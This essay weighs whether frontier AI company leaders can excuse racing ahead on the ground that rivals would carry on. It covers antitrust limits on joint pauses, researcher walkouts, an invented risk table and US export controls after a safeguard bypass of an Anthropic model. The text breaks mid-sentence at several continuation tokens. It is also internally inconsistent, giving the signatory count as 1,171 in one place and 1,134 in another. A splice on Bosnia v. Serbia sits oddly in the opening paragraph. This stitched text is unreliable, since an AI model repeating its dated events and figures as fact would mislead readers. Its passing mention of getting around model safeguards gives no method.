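In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (discussed in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). If every company has this preference, all of them would be content to slow down together, and each carries on only because it expects the others to. The claim that the others would carry on is then true because every company believes it. Each leader can help to make it false by publicly offering to slow down and letting outsiders check. The judges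 in *Bosnia v. Serbia* likewise refused to excuse a state on the ground that its efforts alone would have failed.

A company might instead want to continue even if all its rivals stopped, because it could then win. In that case, its rivals' behaviour is not its real reason for continuing. Felstead quotes a paper by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that describes the race this way, with each company believing it gains by defecting from an agreement. We can learn which description fits a company by watching what it does when others offer to stop. A 2023 open letter asked all AI companies to pause for six months, and none did, but no company had offered to stop first.

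Agreements among competitors also face a legal obstacle. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output, whatever its purpose. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

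The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, evaluators test advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have made them safe. Felstead thinks the risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and much larger if they sign a contract. Separate contracts with a common auditor would fall in between. But the features that make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

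This worry soon reached the courts when, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to improve their products more slowly. Such an agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

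Even without a ruling, a lawsuit makes the legal obstacle more than a pretext. The companies also tried to remove that obstacle by asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Executives who seek permission to slow down together and do not get it have a fair excuse for not signing an agreement to do so.

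They do not have the same excuse for their own training runs, since a company that slows down alone makes no agreement with anyone. On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, everyone would know the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks did not support a slowdown, and had spent the day promoting the argument that it would let America's adversaries catch up. But his challenge was reasonable, and Anthropic's delay, announced eleven weeks later, partly met it.

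The government meanwhile chose a looser arrangement. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Better controls may help people who want to stop a dangerous run at one of these companies, but they don't assure any company that its rivals will slow down.

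### What senior researchers can do

Researchers asked for a way to slow the AI race before their chief executives did. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then become too capable for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing such research.

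*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the signatories as wanting tools to use if necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin, ask their employers for anything, or promise to stop work themselves. This is understandable, since they believed that competition put every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But several signatories could do much more than sign a letter, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Amodei.

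John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. He also valued the statement for creating common knowledge. A researcher at one company may privately want to slow down without knowing that researchers elsewhere do too. They can all learn this from a public list of names, and each knows that the others have learned it as well. That makes it harder to use a rival's supposed eagerness to race as an excuse.

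Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different reason for signing: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If nobody is willing to go first, each person may be right to predict that the others will continue, but this does not show that any of them is unable to stop.

Senior researchers' main individual power is to withhold their work. Karpf mentions that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. Companies probably wouldn't pay that much for people they could replace within days, so these researchers have less reason than the ten engineers to say that refusing would change nothing. They can also afford to refuse more easily than most people.

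Their influence over company policy is less certain. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement in July, and in September Zuckerberg publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown. At Anthropic, Amodei had signed the statement himself and used its title for his essay, so we cannot tell how much his staff influenced him.

Resigning can have effects outside the company. In September an Anthropic employee resigned publicly and warned of disaster. Berkowitz credits the resignation with bringing the AI safety debate to wide public attention the week Amodei published his plan. An employee who cannot halt anything can therefore make it more likely that others will act.

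Researchers could do far more by acting together. OpenAI's staff forced their board to reverse itself in 2023 by threatening to resign, and they could presumably use the same threat against a dangerous training run. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work for several competing companies, so a joint refusal by the most skilled of them would slow the rivals as well. Such a refusal would be very difficult to organise, and many signatories would probably not join, but they cannot be sure of that without asking one another.

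### Whether staying in the race lowers the risk

Leaders have a better argument against stopping than that it would be futile. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown which let the least cautious companies catch up "could leave everyone less safe". If that is right, a company that stopped alone would put a more dangerous one in the lead. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a careful company also improves the others, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says the companies then become much more interested in those practices.

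There is some evidence for this effect. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. But the example also counts against the excuse that others would carry on. If rivals copy Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, they might also copy its delays. A defender of the excuse would have to say that rivals copy easy precautions but not demanding ones. That is plausible, but it would make the race to the top much less valuable.

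Amodei concludes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The first claim is that leaders lack the capacity to stop it, and the second implies that they should not do so even if they could. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he has personal reasons to care about delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He nevertheless thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. On his view, the benefits of AI are a reason not to stop for good, but they do not rule out going more slowly.

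He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Its rivals might continue in that case, so he does not think their continuing is enough to justify Anthropic's doing so. The justification depends on his belief that Anthropic makes the outcome better by taking part.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put figures on this belief. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. The risk of disaster is then 20 per cent if Anthropic gets there first and 40 per cent if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, the overall risk is 30 per cent. The other figures in the following table are also invented, to show what the argument depends on.

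| What Anthropic does | Chance that it is first | Risk if it is first | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the race | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Leaves, and rivals change nothing | 0% | – | 40% | 40% |
| Leaves, and rivals hurry less | 0% | – | 25% | 25% |
| Delays alone | 45% | 18% | 40% | 30.1% |
| Delays, and rivals follow | 50% | 18% | 36% | 27% |

Leaving the race is a mistake if rivals would go on exactly as before, but an improvement if Anthropic's presence makes them hurry and their risk would fall below 30 per cent without it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks this pressure is important, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, and that this draws other companies into both races. Amodei grants that being ahead "accelerates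 the field" and that a company need not be in front to set an example, though he thinks a leading company's example works better.

A delay by Anthropic alone makes almost no difference to the overall risk in the table, because it makes Anthropic's model safer but also less likely to come first. This result depends on the assumption that rivals are twice as dangerous. The case for slowing down alone is stronger if rivals are more careful. If the risk with a rival in front were only 25 per cent, for example, the same delay would lower the overall risk from 22.5 to about 21.9 per cent.

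An executive is badly placed to estimate how careful rivals are. Felstead observes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If three companies each continue because each believes it is the most careful, at least two are mistaken, and all three add to the race. A leader who relies on this argument should at least want outsiders to test it. Karpf doubts that evaluators invited by the companies can do this, because the companies can offer them much better-paid jobs and no government enforces the evaluators' findings.

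In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar choice. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons, but a colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams used the case to argue that a person's own commitments matter as well as the consequences. Even if only consequences count, George has a better argument for taking the job than an AI leader has for staying in front, because George would slow the research by working half-heartedly. An AI leader trying to win the race speeds up development, and has to show that taking extra care makes up for that.

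Competition with China limits how long American companies could wait. Amodei wrote that if they slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so by slowing down together they could gain at most about a year, whereas he would like one or two. For a longer slowdown, the excuse that others would carry on may well be true unless China agrees to take part. But it gives American companies no reason to leave the available months unused. Anthropic's six weeks are about 12 to 23 per cent of a 6 to 12 month lead.

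As more companies stop, those that continue have less of an excuse. On Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, an executive in a race between three companies scores 1/3, but would score 1 if both rivals had stopped.

### What governments can stop

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a leading company from offering its most advanced models. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a call that his team had found a way around the safeguards of Fable, a new Anthropic model. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. According to Fortune (2026), the call set off the events that led the Commerce Department to impose export controls four days after Fable's launch, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models.

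Kahn (2026) reports that the controls forced Anthropic to disable its Mythos model for all users for two weeks. On the day the department said it would relax the controls, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the government applied similar pressure to all the leading American companies at once, their executives could no longer say that American rivals would carry on.

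These measures stopped companies from releasing models but not from training them. They did not bind Chinese developers or guarantee that the government would act again. But a legal duty to stop would remove much of the difficulty companies face in reaching an agreement. Felstead points out that companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring with one another. Amodei has asked for legislation that would block the training or deployment of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

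A leader's capacity to prevent harm includes influence over governments. Jassy had no authority over Anthropic, yet his call helped bring about a halt there. Such influence is a form of leverage in John Ruggie's sense, and it is relevant when an executive claims that nothing can restrain the competition.

Executives have also used their influence to prevent restraints. In May 2026 Trump was considering an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks led a last-minute push against the order, and that Trump backed off, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order would not have stopped anyone from training a model, but executives who help defeat even voluntary checks on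 their rivals are less able to excuse themselves later by saying that those rivals would have carried on unchecked.
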